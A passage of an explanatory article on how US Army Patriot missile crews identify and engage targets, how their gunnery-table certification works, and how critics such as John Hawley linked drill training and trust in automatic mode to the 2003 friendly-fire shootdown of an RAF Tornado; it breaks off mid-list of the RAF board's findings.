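# Patriot crew certification and the critique of rote drill training

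## How a Patriot crew decides to fire

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army has operated since 1984. It defends airfields, ports, cities and troops against aircraft and cruise missiles and, since upgrades that began in 1988, against short-range ballistic missiles. Small crews run it from consoles. The Army assesses their readiness with gunnery tables, a numbered series of training tasks and tests, and certifies a crew when it passes the required test. Crews prepare partly by drill, repeating a fixed sequence of actions until they can perform it without deliberation. After Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Army board of inquiry and several Army researchers criticised that preparation. Their criticism concerns what a crew does in the minutes, sometimes the seconds, before a launch.

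### The battery and the people in it

A battery has one radar, one engagement control station (the manned control van), a generator truck, a truck carrying antenna masts and up to eight launchers. The radar steers its beam electronically across one sector of sky, and the crew has to turn the whole unit on its mount to look elsewhere. Each launcher carries four missiles of the older types. A launcher holds 16 of the newer PAC-3 missiles, which are smaller and destroy their targets by hitting them, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a reference chapter from about 2000.

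Once a soldier turns a launcher's key switch to remote, its crew has one minute to get at least 90 metres away. The control van then operates the launcher over a data link. During the air battle, the van is the only manned station in the battery.

Three people work inside the engagement control station. The tactical control officer and the tactical control assistant, an enlisted operator, sit at two display consoles, and a communications operator handles the radios. In the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual that predates the upgrades against ballistic missiles, the operator at one console starts and monitors engagements, and the operator at the other makes sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. The assistant presses the engage switch.

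A tactical director and an assistant oversee the batteries from a similar van at battalion level, the information and coordination central. The van has no radar of its own. Its computer combines tracks from up to six batteries, works out which tracks are of the same object, and recommends which battery should fire.

The person who presses the switch may not have the authority to order the shot. In its field manual on air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) calls the linked commanders who can authorize an engagement the "kill chain". When the battalion controls the fire in semi-automatic mode, its assistant sends an engage command, an alert appears on the battery's screen, and the battery's assistant carries out the command. Above the battalion, the Air Force has operational control of Patriot units in a theatre of war. Until the second shootdown of 2003, a battery could fire in self-defence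 without asking. The Air Force then withdrew that permission, and it still held the authority for every Patriot shot when John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote about the system in 2017.

The Army's 2020 manual calls for commanders to delegate authorization to the lowest level possible. But *FM 44-85* (1997), the Army's doctrine manual for Patriot battalions, told units to expect tight central control whenever friendly aircraft dominated the sky, to prevent fratricide (killing one's own or allied forces).

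### One track, from radar to queue

Suppose an aircraft is flying towards a port that the battery defends. The radar detects it, and the computer in the control van opens a track, which is a record of the aircraft's position and movement that the radar keeps updating. The battery reports the track to the battalion, which sends back anything other units know about it.

Two easily confused judgments follow. Classification determines what kind of object the track is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery). Identification determines whether it is friendly or hostile. The software makes a first judgment on both. Classification errors are serious because the type of object determines how urgent the track appears and which rules of engagement apply.

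The 1987 U.S. Army manual describes a points system for identifying tracks. The software adds points when a track fits a friendly pattern, such as flying along an agreed safe corridor or below a set speed. It subtracts points when the track enters a prohibited zone, jams the radar or appears suddenly at low level. The total determines whether the track is labeled friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The point values come in three fixed sets, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight path can receive different labels depending on which set the unit has loaded.

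One input is friend-or-foe interrogation, in which the battery sends a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder or the wrong code is silent too.

The next test is the weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets. Under "weapons free," the system may automatically engage unknown and hostile tracks. Under "weapons tight," it may automatically engage only hostile tracks. Under "weapons hold," it engages nothing automatically, but an operator can still fire on a hostile track manually. No track is eligible for engagement while it is labelled a friend.

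The software then calculates the time left to launch, which is the time the aircraft needs to reach the port minus the time a Patriot missile needs to meet it there. If the aircraft is 100 seconds away and the missile needs 40, the crew has 60 seconds in which a launch will still protect the port. The software ranks all eligible tracks by the importance of what they threaten and by time, recalculates every second, and shows them as a queue of targets to engage.

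Up to this point the two engagement modes work the same way, and the operators can intervene throughout. They can relabel a track, which overrides the software's label, but a valid reply to the most secure interrogation mode makes the track a "true friend" whatever the operator chose. Operators can also change the weapons control status, drop a track, or tell the software to restart its identification.

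### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, the software queues tracks in a recommended order of engagement, but no missile launches until the assistant selects a track and presses the switch. The computer then checks one last time for a hold order or a change of label, sends one more friend-or-foe challenge, picks a launcher and fires. A valid secure reply cancels the shot. If the interrogation equipment is not working, the software skips the challenge and the launch goes ahead.

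In automatic mode the queue is the same, but the number beside each track is a countdown to launch. The system fires when the countdown ends unless somebody stops it. The 1987 manual describes an "operator override time", which guarantees that a track stays on the screen for a minimum time before an automatic launch. The unit can set this minimum from 0 to 30 seconds. If it is set to zero, the crew has no guaranteed time to review the track.

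To stop an automatic shot, an operator can relabel the track as a friend, put a hold on it, or change the weapons control status for the area. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile after launch, as the decision chart in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) shows. Switching off the radar's transmissions also destroys any Patriot missiles in the air, but the battery loses every track it holds.

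The crew can intervene in several ways, yet Hawley argues that automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few points at which an operator can influence its logic. These accounts are compatible because most of the crew's options are vetoes on single tracks or blanket orders for an area, which do not let an operator adjust how the software weighs an ambiguous track during the countdown.

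*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Semi-automatic mode fits level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Automatic mode fits level six, where the operator has a limited time to veto. If the crew does nothing, the battery fires at the aircraft in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

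Sources differ on which mode the Army first meant crews to use. The 1987 manual calls automatic the preferred engagement mode because of the expected intensity of future wars. Hawley, who worked on studies of Patriot during its development, recalls that when the system was fielded, guidance told units not to use automatic mode.

### Seconds for missiles, minutes for aircraft

Ballistic missiles are the strongest reason for having an automatic mode. A Scud-type missile descends at about 1.5 kilometres per second, so one that the radar first tracks 60 kilometres from the port arrives in 40 seconds. If the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, the crew has 25 seconds to decide. A jet at 250 metres per second takes four minutes to cover the same distance, which leaves the crew 225 seconds if the interceptor again needs 15. These are round figures for illustration, and real engagements vary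 widely, but this difference in time is why Hawley, despite his doubts about automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a human to take part in each step.

Some aircraft leave the crew far less time to decide. One that flies low behind a ridge may not appear on radar until it is close, and an anti-radiation missile, which targets the crew's own radar, can also cut the decision to seconds.

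Aircraft also require more judgment than ballistic missiles. Friendly aircraft share the sky with hostile ones and can look much like them on a screen, so the crew can use the extra minutes to call the battalion, ask who is flying in the area, and look again at the track. A correctly classified ballistic missile usually doesn't raise the question of whether it is friendly. But if the "missile" is actually an aircraft or nothing at all, the crew has the least time to make its hardest judgment.

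This pulls training in two directions. A crew facing real ballistic missiles needs to carry out a known sequence quickly, and repetition is a sensible way to teach that. With aircraft, the crew often needs to pause and know what to ask. The same people at the same consoles have to do both, sometimes within the same hour. According to the 1997 U.S. Army manual, the radar picks up aircraft at shorter range while it is searching for ballistic missiles, which leaves less time for decisions about aircraft, where more thought is needed.

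### Watching a machine decide

Engineers call the crew's role supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process from moment to moment while a human sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Hawley and colleagues describe this as a different job from operating a weapon by hand, and in some ways a harder one. They cite vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people struggle to monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An operator who has stopped following the air picture is less likely to notice a track with the wrong label.

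A second difficulty is automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of an automated system's recommendations. Hawley and colleagues take the idea from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who observed that relying on automated decisions can make people less attentive to contradictory information. In a Patriot van, this weakens the protection that semi-automatic mode is supposed to give. An assistant who presses the switch whenever a track reaches the top of the queue produces much the same result as automatic mode, with a delay of a few seconds. Human control is a safeguard only if the operator has some reason to reject the system's recommendation, and the time and confidence to do so.

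Hawley and colleagues also borrow the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skilled routine, such as entering commands, following stored rules, and solving problems for which no rule exists. Automation takes over much of the routine work and many of the rule-based tasks, leaving the operator with the unfamiliar problems. Drill teaches routines and rules well, but it is much less clear that it prepares operators for unfamiliar problems.

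The Army treats drill and judgment as compatible. In its 2020 manual, it calls for soldiers who are comfortable in ambiguous situations and says that units reinforce competence through "progressively stressing drills and exercises and challenging certifications". Hawley counters that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one, and he has come to doubt that even well-trained people can supervise such a system reliably. They disagree about whether a crew that has passed its tests can recognise that the machine's recommendation is wrong and stop the shot in time.

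## The twelve gunnery tables

A Patriot crew normally has to pass Table VIII of the twelve gunnery tables before it takes on a real mission. The tasks become harder as the table numbers rise. The first four tables deal with individual soldiers and the other eight with whole crews.

### Tank gunnery and drill manuals

Gunnery tables are older than Patriot. The U.S. Army's *Tank Gunnery* (1961) required every tank crewman to pass 16 tests, each within a time limit, before firing the practice tables that used smaller ammunition. Light cavalry units, which fire machine guns, grenade launchers and anti-tank missiles, have tables at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. According to *Light Cavalry Tables*, a chapter of an Army gunnery manual, the engagements on each table should resemble typical battlefield tasks as closely as safety and resources allow on a live-fire range.

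Patriot's tables have the same three levels, but a Patriot crew can pass them without launching a missile, by fighting simulated air battles on its own consoles. The U.S. Army's *Training Devices and Aerial Targets*, a chapter of the *Air Defense Artillery Reference Handbook* (2000), describes "embedded trainers", programs in the control van's computers that simulate an air battle. Operators in the battery and battalion vans use them to practise detecting, identifying and engaging targets while an enemy jams the radar. The air defence school also had a larger simulator with eight copies of the operator consoles and a station where an instructor ran the battle. Soldiers use the other ten Patriot training devices in the chapter to learn to set up, load, operate or repair the equipment.

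Without difficulty ratings for simulated battles, a pass in one unit may mean something quite different from a pass in another. Army researchers worked on this problem for short-range air defence weapons in the 1980s. *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria* describes more than 200 scenarios, indexed by difficulty, and cut-off scores for judging crews. The researchers briefed the air defence school on draft standards in September 1988 and expected these to feed into gunnery tables, but they had not yet tested whether a good score reflected real competence.

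The material behind Patriot's own tables was spread over several manuals. Drill manuals from 1992 covered how a crew sets up and takes down the control van, radar and launchers, and how it reloads missiles. Technical manuals covered switches and maintenance checks. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *FM 44-85, Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) covered tactics for commanders, their staffs and the officers at the consoles. The handbook's bibliography (The Black Vault hosts a copy) also lists a 1995 volume on Patriot tactics and techniques and a 1999 supplement on the changes that came with the PAC-3 upgrade. In addition, each battalion had its own tactical standing operating procedures, in effect a local rulebook.

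The Army later had a manual for Patriot gunnery alone, the *Patriot Brigade Gunnery Program*. RallyPoint's *Patriot Master Gunner*, a page about the course for sergeants who plan and evaluate gunnery training, gives its date as December 2008. The best earlier worked example is one battalion's programme, whose task list cites the drill, technical and tactical manuals and the battalion's own procedures.

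### Tables I to IV: the individual soldier

The programme belonged to the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment (5-7 ADA). Hawley and Anna Mares, colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory, printed the task list in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007) to show unit trainers how their advice might work in practice.

Other battalions may have set different tasks or deadlines. Hawley and Mares describe only the parts of the programme that concern air defence operations, and their list covers the battery but not the crew of the battalion's van. 5-7 ADA called the whole thing a "check ride" programme, a term from aviation, where an examiner watches a pilot fly.

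Table I has 13 tasks, all about equipment. The soldier practises setting up and taking down the van and radar, runs maintenance checks on the van, radar, generators and radios, and learns to start the system using the automatic and manual methods. Table II covers the console. The soldier learns every switch, indicator and data page, the symbols on the screen and the alert states, and then performs "ready for action" drills, which prepare the system to fight.

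Table III introduces the first air battles. Before fighting them, the soldier learns what the battery can do, how to plan a defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, what to report, and the "fix or fight" criteria for deciding whether to stop and repair a fault or keep fighting with it. The battles are at difficulty levels 1 to 4. The Army calls these Reticule Aim Levels (RAL), and 5-7 ADA's programme uses them up to 16.

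Table IV is the first certification test. Some of its nine tasks are basic, such as holding a licence to drive the equipment and checking a five-ton truck. The soldier also sets up and starts the system, fights one air battle at level 5 against hostile aircraft and ballistic missiles, and shows knowledge of the system, the reporting rules and the battalion's procedures. 5-7 ADA describes level 5 as a low-intensity air battle.

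One Table IV task, starting the system "with mapping as required by the terrain", involves several steps described in the U.S. Army's 1987 manual. The tactical control officer or assistant studies a map and the terrain, then enters the lowest angle at which the radar should search. The radar scans the terrain, and the operator adjusts the limit to follow hills and valleys. If the limit is too high, a low-flying aircraft may go undetected, and if it is too low, the radar searches hillsides needlessly. The operator also marks areas that the terrain hides, so that the software can warn the crew when a target may disappear behind a ridge before the missile reaches it.

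Soldiers in 5-7 ADA had to finish Tables I to IV within 90 days of joining the unit. Unit staff often told Hawley and Mares's research team that new enlisted operators had officially passed Table IV before leaving their Army school. Trainers in the units generally didn't believe that the new arrivals met the standard, and people said the same about new officers. Hawley and Mares take no position on who was right, but they recommend repeating the material, particularly if more than a month has passed since school. They agree with 5-7 ADA's description of air battle skills as "highly perishable".

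### Tables V to XII: the crew

The soldier trains as part of a crew from Table V onwards. The intermediate and advanced blocks each consist of an air battle table, a movement table, a full rehearsal and a test.

| Table | Who | Content | Scenario level | Deadline after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Individual | Setting up, checking and starting the equipment | None | |
| II | Individual | Console, symbols, ready-for-action drills | None | |
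| III | Individual | Basic air battle management | 1–4 | |
| IV | Individual | Basic certification test | 5 | 90 days |
| V | Crew | Intermediate air battle management | 6–9 | |
| VI | Crew | Moving and setting up by day | None | |
| VII | Crew | Rehearsal of V and VI | Not given | |
| VIII | Crew | Intermediate certification test | 11 | 180 days |
| IX | Crew | Advanced air battle management | 12–15 | |
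| X | Crew | Moving and setting up by night | None | |
| XI | Crew | Rehearsal of IX and X | Not given | |
| XII | Crew | Advanced certification test | 16 | 270 days |

In Table V the crew designs a defence for the scenario it is about to fight, prepares its data books and processes the airspace coordination order, which is higher headquarters' plan for how friendly forces will use the sky. It then fights air battles at levels 6 to 9 and works through the procedure for a missile that fails to launch. In Table VI the crew reconnoitres and occupies a new site, takes the battery down, sets it up again, establishes radio links and runs a command post. All the crew tables carry the heading "under varying NBC conditions", meaning nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

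The advanced block repeats the intermediate one with harder scenarios, and the move takes place at night. Tables VIII and XII list the same seven tasks, word for word. Table XII requires more knowledge of battalion and brigade tactics. The only other listed difference is the air battle, which goes from level 11 ("mid-intensity") to level 16 ("high-intensity").

Table XII is therefore harder mostly because of its scenarios, which the task list doesn't describe. The word "intensity" suggests more targets arriving faster, although Hawley and Mares don't explain how the Army calculated the levels. If the levels do measure the number and speed of targets, they may not show how hard those targets are to identify, since a battle can have many easy targets and a quiet one can include a very confusing track.

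After Table XII, soldiers in 5-7 ADA began sustainment training, which lasted as long as they stayed in the unit. They read manuals, attended tactical seminars and took periodic refresher training. Hawley and Mares called the overall design "an excellent structure" for the kind of training they wanted, but they doubted that 270 days was enough to produce an expert.

### Sergeant Jones's seven months

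The programme includes two sample forms for tracking progress, one for individuals and one for crews. The individual form is filled in for a Sergeant Jones, who arrived on 4 April 1994. Jones passed Table IV on 10 June (67 days after arriving), Table VIII on 10 September (159 days) and Table XII on 24 October (203 days). Jones would have met 5-7 ADA's deadlines for these tables with 23, 21 and 67 days to spare.

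The forms' heading names a battery of a different battalion, the 6th Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery, and both forms are marked as samples, so Jones may never have existed. The task list cites the 1999 supplement, so it must be newer than the forms. The forms still suggest that Patriot units had a twelve-table system by 1994, and they show the pace that the people who filled them in considered normal.

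Jones passed the tables at an uneven pace. He passed Table V, intermediate air battle management, only 10 days after Table IV, but Table VI, the daytime move, took another 47 days, the longest gap on the form. The pace picked up after Table VIII. Jones passed advanced air battle management 14 days later, the night move 4 days after that, and the full rehearsal 2 days after the night move. The form records only the dates of passing, so the long gap could include leave or other duties, and the hours Jones spent at a console are unknown. The dates do show that a soldier could pass the advanced air battle table two weeks after the intermediate test.

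The second form lists the whole crew. The tactical control officer was Second Lieutenant Farrell, who arrived on 17 March 1994. Jones was the tactical control assistant, and Specialist Lease, who arrived in October 1993, operated the communications equipment. All three have the same dates for Tables VIII and XII because they took them as a crew. Farrell had been in the unit for 177 days at Table VIII, three days under 5-7 ADA's limit.

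Lease had been there for 319 days, far beyond the 180-day limit. Lease may have certified earlier with another crew, or the rule may not have applied in that battalion in 1994. Either way, certifying a crew on time can be difficult because each soldier's deadline runs from the day of arrival, but the test needs three people, who arrive at different times.

According to this record, Farrell, who held the Army's lowest officer rank, passed the highest of the twelve tables a little over seven months after arriving in the unit.

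### What Table VIII tests

These are the seven tasks on 5-7 ADA's Table VIII, in slightly plainer words:

1. Plan and carry out the reconnaissance and occupation of a new position.
2. Take the battery down for a move.
3. Set the battery up.
4. Conduct air defence operations against hostile aircraft.
5. Conduct air defence operations against ballistic missiles.
6. Reload missiles.
7. Set up and run a command post.

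Two of the seven are air battles, and the other five concern moving, setting up, reloading and running the site. The imbalance is larger across the whole programme, where 12 of the 82 listed tasks are air battles.

These counts are only a rough guide, because the list gives no weights and its lines vary enormously in size. Getting a driving licence is one line and so is an entire air battle, though a crew might spend a morning on the first and a month on the second. At Table VIII, 5-7 ADA also required soldiers to demonstrate knowledge of battalion and brigade tactics, in addition to the seven tasks.

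Some of the set-up work also affects the air battle, because a crew that does it carelessly will have a worse air picture to judge from later. When a crew starts the system at a new site, it enters the places the battery must defend, the corridors friendly aircraft will use and the points system the software uses to identify tracks. The 1987 manual gives several examples of what can go wrong. A battery does not defend its own position unless the crew enters it as a defended asset. If neighbouring batteries load different identification settings, they may label the same aircraft differently, and somebody at battalion has to resolve the conflict. If a crew enters its location or alignment badly, its radar may report an aircraft in a slightly different place from where neighbouring radars report it.

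The titles of the two air battle tasks already specify the target, "hostile aircraft" in one and ballistic missiles in the other. Nothing on the list covers a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled as hostile, a misclassified track, or a decision to hold fire.

The Army knew that crews might have to correct the software. The 1987 manual describes a case in which the software has labelled a track unknown or hostile, but the aircraft then gives a valid reply in Mode 3, one of the less secure identification codes. The officer may have to override the label and mark the track as a friend. None of the 82 tasks mentions this case, although it would be straightforward to test because there is a cue on the screen and a correct response to it.

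The entries closest to practice in recognizing friendly aircraft are the tasks in Tables V and IX on processing the airspace coordination order. These tasks help protect friendly aircraft because the order tells the crew what airspace its own side is using. But crews do them before the battle, so operators get no practice in noticing, with a countdown running, that an aircraft outside the planned routes may still be friendly.

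The scenarios may well have contained more than the list shows. The 2000 handbook includes identification among the skills that the embedded trainers teach, and a trainer at 5-7 ADA could have put a friendly jet with a broken transponder into a level 11 battle. The task list shows what the battalion chose to name as a requirement, but it is weaker evidence of what crews saw on their screens. The scenarios and the evaluators' records would be needed to find out how often friendly aircraft were misidentified in the scenarios and how crews responded.

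Hawley and Mares, whose team had watched Patriot training and interviewed people in the units, thought a crew certified at Table VIII could handle situations in which "things are as they appear to be" but might have trouble with more ambiguous ones. People they interviewed often said that Table VIII amounted to a learner's permit. This is expert judgment based on observation and interviews. They did not test Table VIII crews on confusing tracks and count the errors.

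Another Patriot battalion, the 4th Battalion, 3rd Air Defense Artillery, was tested on a mixture of tasks similar to 5-7 ADA's when it took Table VIII in 2014. The U.S. Army's *4-3 ADA Conducts Certification Training* lists site reconnaissance, system setup, communications, engagement and force operations, maintenance and air battle management. Seven years after Hawley and Mares's report, the test still combined fighting the air battle with a large amount of moving and maintaining equipment.

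### Go, no-go and the evaluator

To pass a table, a soldier in 5-7 ADA needed a "Go" on every task that applied to their position. In go/no-go scoring, the evaluator decides only whether the performance met the standard, and a good result on one task can't make up for a failure on another.

Table VIII has no overall mark, so the five equipment tasks do not count for five-sevenths of the result. A crew that fails the aircraft battle fails the table, however quickly it sets up its battery. The five-to-two split can still influence how a unit spends its time, since a battery commander who needs a "Go" on all seven tasks has to find training days for all seven.

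Go/no-go scoring suits some of the tasks better than others. It works well for setting up a battery, which has a time limit and a visible end, so two competent evaluators would probably agree on the result. *1-62 ADA completes gunnery certification* (Lessmeister, 2015) reports on a Patriot battalion taking Table VIII in Texas, and one of its photographs shows an evaluator watching a soldier race to meet the time standard. At the end of the set-up, soldiers in the control van check that all the launchers are operational by looking for a green light beside each launcher's status.

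An air battle gives the evaluator more to interpret, although parts of it are also clear-cut. The 1987 manual describes an alert that prompts the operator to help classify a jamming aircraft. The operator calls up two traces on the screen and compares them. If the traces match and are the same distance apart, the target is probably not jamming, and the operator enters 0. If they match but the distance differs, it is probably a repeater, a type of jammer, and the operator enters 1. An operator who can't tell enters 2. The operator is judging an uncertain target but has a rule to follow, so an evaluator can mark the answer right or wrong and a crew can learn the task by repetition.

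Suppose a track labeled hostile reaches the top of the queue, but its flight path looks odd. The assistant waits and the officer calls the battalion. Twenty seconds later they learn that the track is hostile, and the crew fires in time. An evaluator might regard this as good practice or as hesitation, and the task list gives no guidance. A single "Go" for the whole battle would not distinguish this crew from one that fired at once without checking.

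Hawley and Mares argue that checks on individual tasks help soldiers build skills but are "not sufficient for judging job competence". To judge competence, they want each certification level to have objective standards for success against benchmark scenarios of known difficulty. They also warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same people, because trainees recognise it and start acting on what they know of the scenario instead of fighting the battle. Certification on a familiar scenario may therefore test little more than memory.

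The evaluators in the published accounts come from inside the unit. Sergeant First Class Kevin Timmons, the master evaluator in Lessmeister's article, belonged to the same battalion as the batteries taking the test. The master gunner course trains sergeants to develop, run and evaluate a unit's gunnery training, so the same person may take part in all three. Units have good reason to use their own evaluators, since few people outside a Patriot battalion know the system well enough to judge a crew. But this also means that a battalion grades its own crews and then uses the results to report its readiness. Hawley and Mares listed the integrity of evaluation among the things for commanders to check, adding "No rubber rulers!" They give no figures on how often evaluators passed crews that should have failed.

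### What a pass permits

Hawley and Mares describe Table VIII as the entry-level standard for Patriot crews. Lessmeister quotes Timmons as saying that, of the twelve tables, Table VIII is the one that allows a unit to qualify for deployment and shows it is ready for a real mission anywhere in the world. 4-3 ADA took the test in 2014 as part of its preparation for an assignment as a contingency force later that year. According to the Army's article, air defence units typically repeat Table VIII about every six months. Patriot soldiers were still training for it in April 2026, when a warrant officer explained its importance in DVIDS's *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA* (2026).

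Hawley and Mares accept that the Army may need fixed dates, such as 180 and 270 days, to report on the status of its units. They object to commanders who treat certified crews as fully qualified, meaning competent to do the whole job in combat. The distinction matters because the deployment rule allows a unit to go to war before its crews reach the advanced tables. Under the rule as Timmons explained it, and with 5-7 ADA's version of the tables, a crew could deploy without passing a simulated air battle above level 11 or the table for moving its battery at night.

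## Trust in the automatic mode and the shootdowns of 2003

Hawley recalls that the Army at first advised against using automatic mode. That guidance did not last, and crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991 and again in 2003, according to Hawley and colleagues.

### A mode borrowed from Safeguard

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the rules for automatic engagement from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once somebody gave the go-ahead, the computer ran nearly the whole battle. Hawley thinks this design was reasonable for Safeguard because commanders in a nuclear war would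 have tolerated very high risks.

Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly jets share the sky with missiles and radar tracks are more ambiguous. Hawley calls the borrowed logic "brittle", meaning it copes badly with unusual or unclear cases. The Army included the automatic mode because it already existed and because some Cold War situations might have called for it. The studies Hawley worked on before 1984 suggested the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft.

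The 1991 Gulf War in practice settled whether to trust the automatic mode, because the Army came home convinced that it had worked against Scuds. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent. Congress's General Accounting Office later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a repost of a December 2004 NBC story. If that finding is roughly right, part of the Army's confidence was based on interceptions that never happened.

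Hawley also heard of "close calls" in 1991, in which automatic mode nearly led crews to fire at friendly aircraft, but these reports were anecdotal. In his account, the Army's self-congratulation turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust.

### The 1992 paper and the test reports

In 1992 Hawley was working on an automation project at Fort Bliss, Texas, then home to the Army's air defence school. He urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, without success. To focus his argument, he wrote the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*. The project ended that year, and the Army did not change its approach. The paper was not published until 2005, two years after the shootdowns.

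Hawley gave the old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootdowns. A warrant officer from the investigating team then told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The claim is hard to check, because the published version discusses the 2003 war and so can't be identical to the 1992 text.

Hawley's *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) is a better guide to what he believed at the time. It reports on work he did for the Army in 1992 and 1993. He warned that "clumsy" automation makes operators lose awareness of the situation and, over time, their skills. When something abnormal happens, they may be slow to notice it and slower to decide what to do. These problems tend to appear in critical, fast-moving moments. He also thought air defence could not do without automation, and he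 proposed building a cheap simulator to study the problem. So he described, about ten years in advance, the general kind of failure that occurred in 2003.

The Army had more specific evidence from its own tests. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) draws on the project team's review of test reports and assessments going back to the 1980s. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Operational tests had repeatedly shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this in later versions, and the information did not reach operator training, tactics or unit procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Human mistakes that evaluators noticed were usually labelled training issues to fix later, and most were not fixed.

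In its 2004 entry *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*, the Pentagon's operational test office found that both the initial operational tests of the PAC-3 version and the 2003 war had "revealed significant problems". Testers had only one flight simulator of the necessary kind, which limited them to one battery at a time. They therefore couldn't use it to study errors that arise when several batteries report to one battalion, and the second shootdown of 2003 involved an error of that sort.

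In a 2007 report, Hawley described the norm among Patriot units as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The phrase appears to come from the Army's classified inquiry reports. British investigators described the crews' training in nearly the same words, but they had exchanged information with the American investigators, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

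Crews had also become less able to question the automatic system. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army lowered the experience level of its crews, cut their training, and tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the battery and battalion vans. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers a briefing on friendly fire by the Army's lessons-learned centre. The centre said that tactical control officers had trained mainly to fight ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

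### False missiles in Kuwait and Jordan

Some crews had good reason to doubt their screens before the war began. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes false missile tracks appearing repeatedly on the displays of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, in Kuwait. Riggs saw them while travelling with the battalion as a reporter for a Dallas television station. Once, the soldiers in the operations centre were focused on what looked like a ballistic missile from Iraq when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. Soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

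The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's on-site trainer couldn't make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews had no way to practise telling them from real ones. An officer wrote daily reports about the problem and told the news team that the reports were going to higher command.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had run into false missile tracks as well. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper for the Army's air defence leadership, Major Douglas (2003) reported that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell each other about the anomalies they saw. Douglas also wrote that soldiers knew very little about the tables of settings loaded into the system at start-up or how these affected the air battle, and that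 units' focus on qualifying at Table VIII limited their ability to carry out their missions.

These reports suggest that not all crews trusted Patriot blindly. The soldiers Riggs met knew that it produced false missiles, but they struggled to work out how to recognise one in the time they had.

### The RAF Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado GR4A returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Many accounts give the date as 22 March, as it still was in London. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

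Ground staff tested the Tornado's encrypted friend-or-foe transponder, known as Mode 4, before the crew started the engines, and it worked. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any challenge during the mission. It concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew would not have known. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, they did their checks and noted that the switches were in the right positions.

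The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed the symbol for one heading straight at the battery. The system sent a friend-or-foe challenge and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and it did. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and the navigator instantly. FlightGlobal gave the range as 25 kilometres and described the operators as newly trained. The RAF board described them as fully trained, and both may be accurate.

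The RAF board estimated that the crew had about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The board's figure is probably the better one for the whole decision, given the evidence it had, and Hawley may have meant a shorter part of the sequence. The difference matters for judging the crew's training, because a minute is long enough to ask another unit who is flying in the area, but 10 seconds leaves time for little except accepting or rejecting the symbol.

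The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. Crews had learned to fire rather than wait. The board listed Patriot's firing doctrine and training among the causes, and noted that the training had covered generic threats but had not taught crews to spot false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq.

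It named several other contributory factors:

- **Classification.** The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they drew on the many types available worldwide. The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on what Iraq was known to have.
- **Rules of engagement.** They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.
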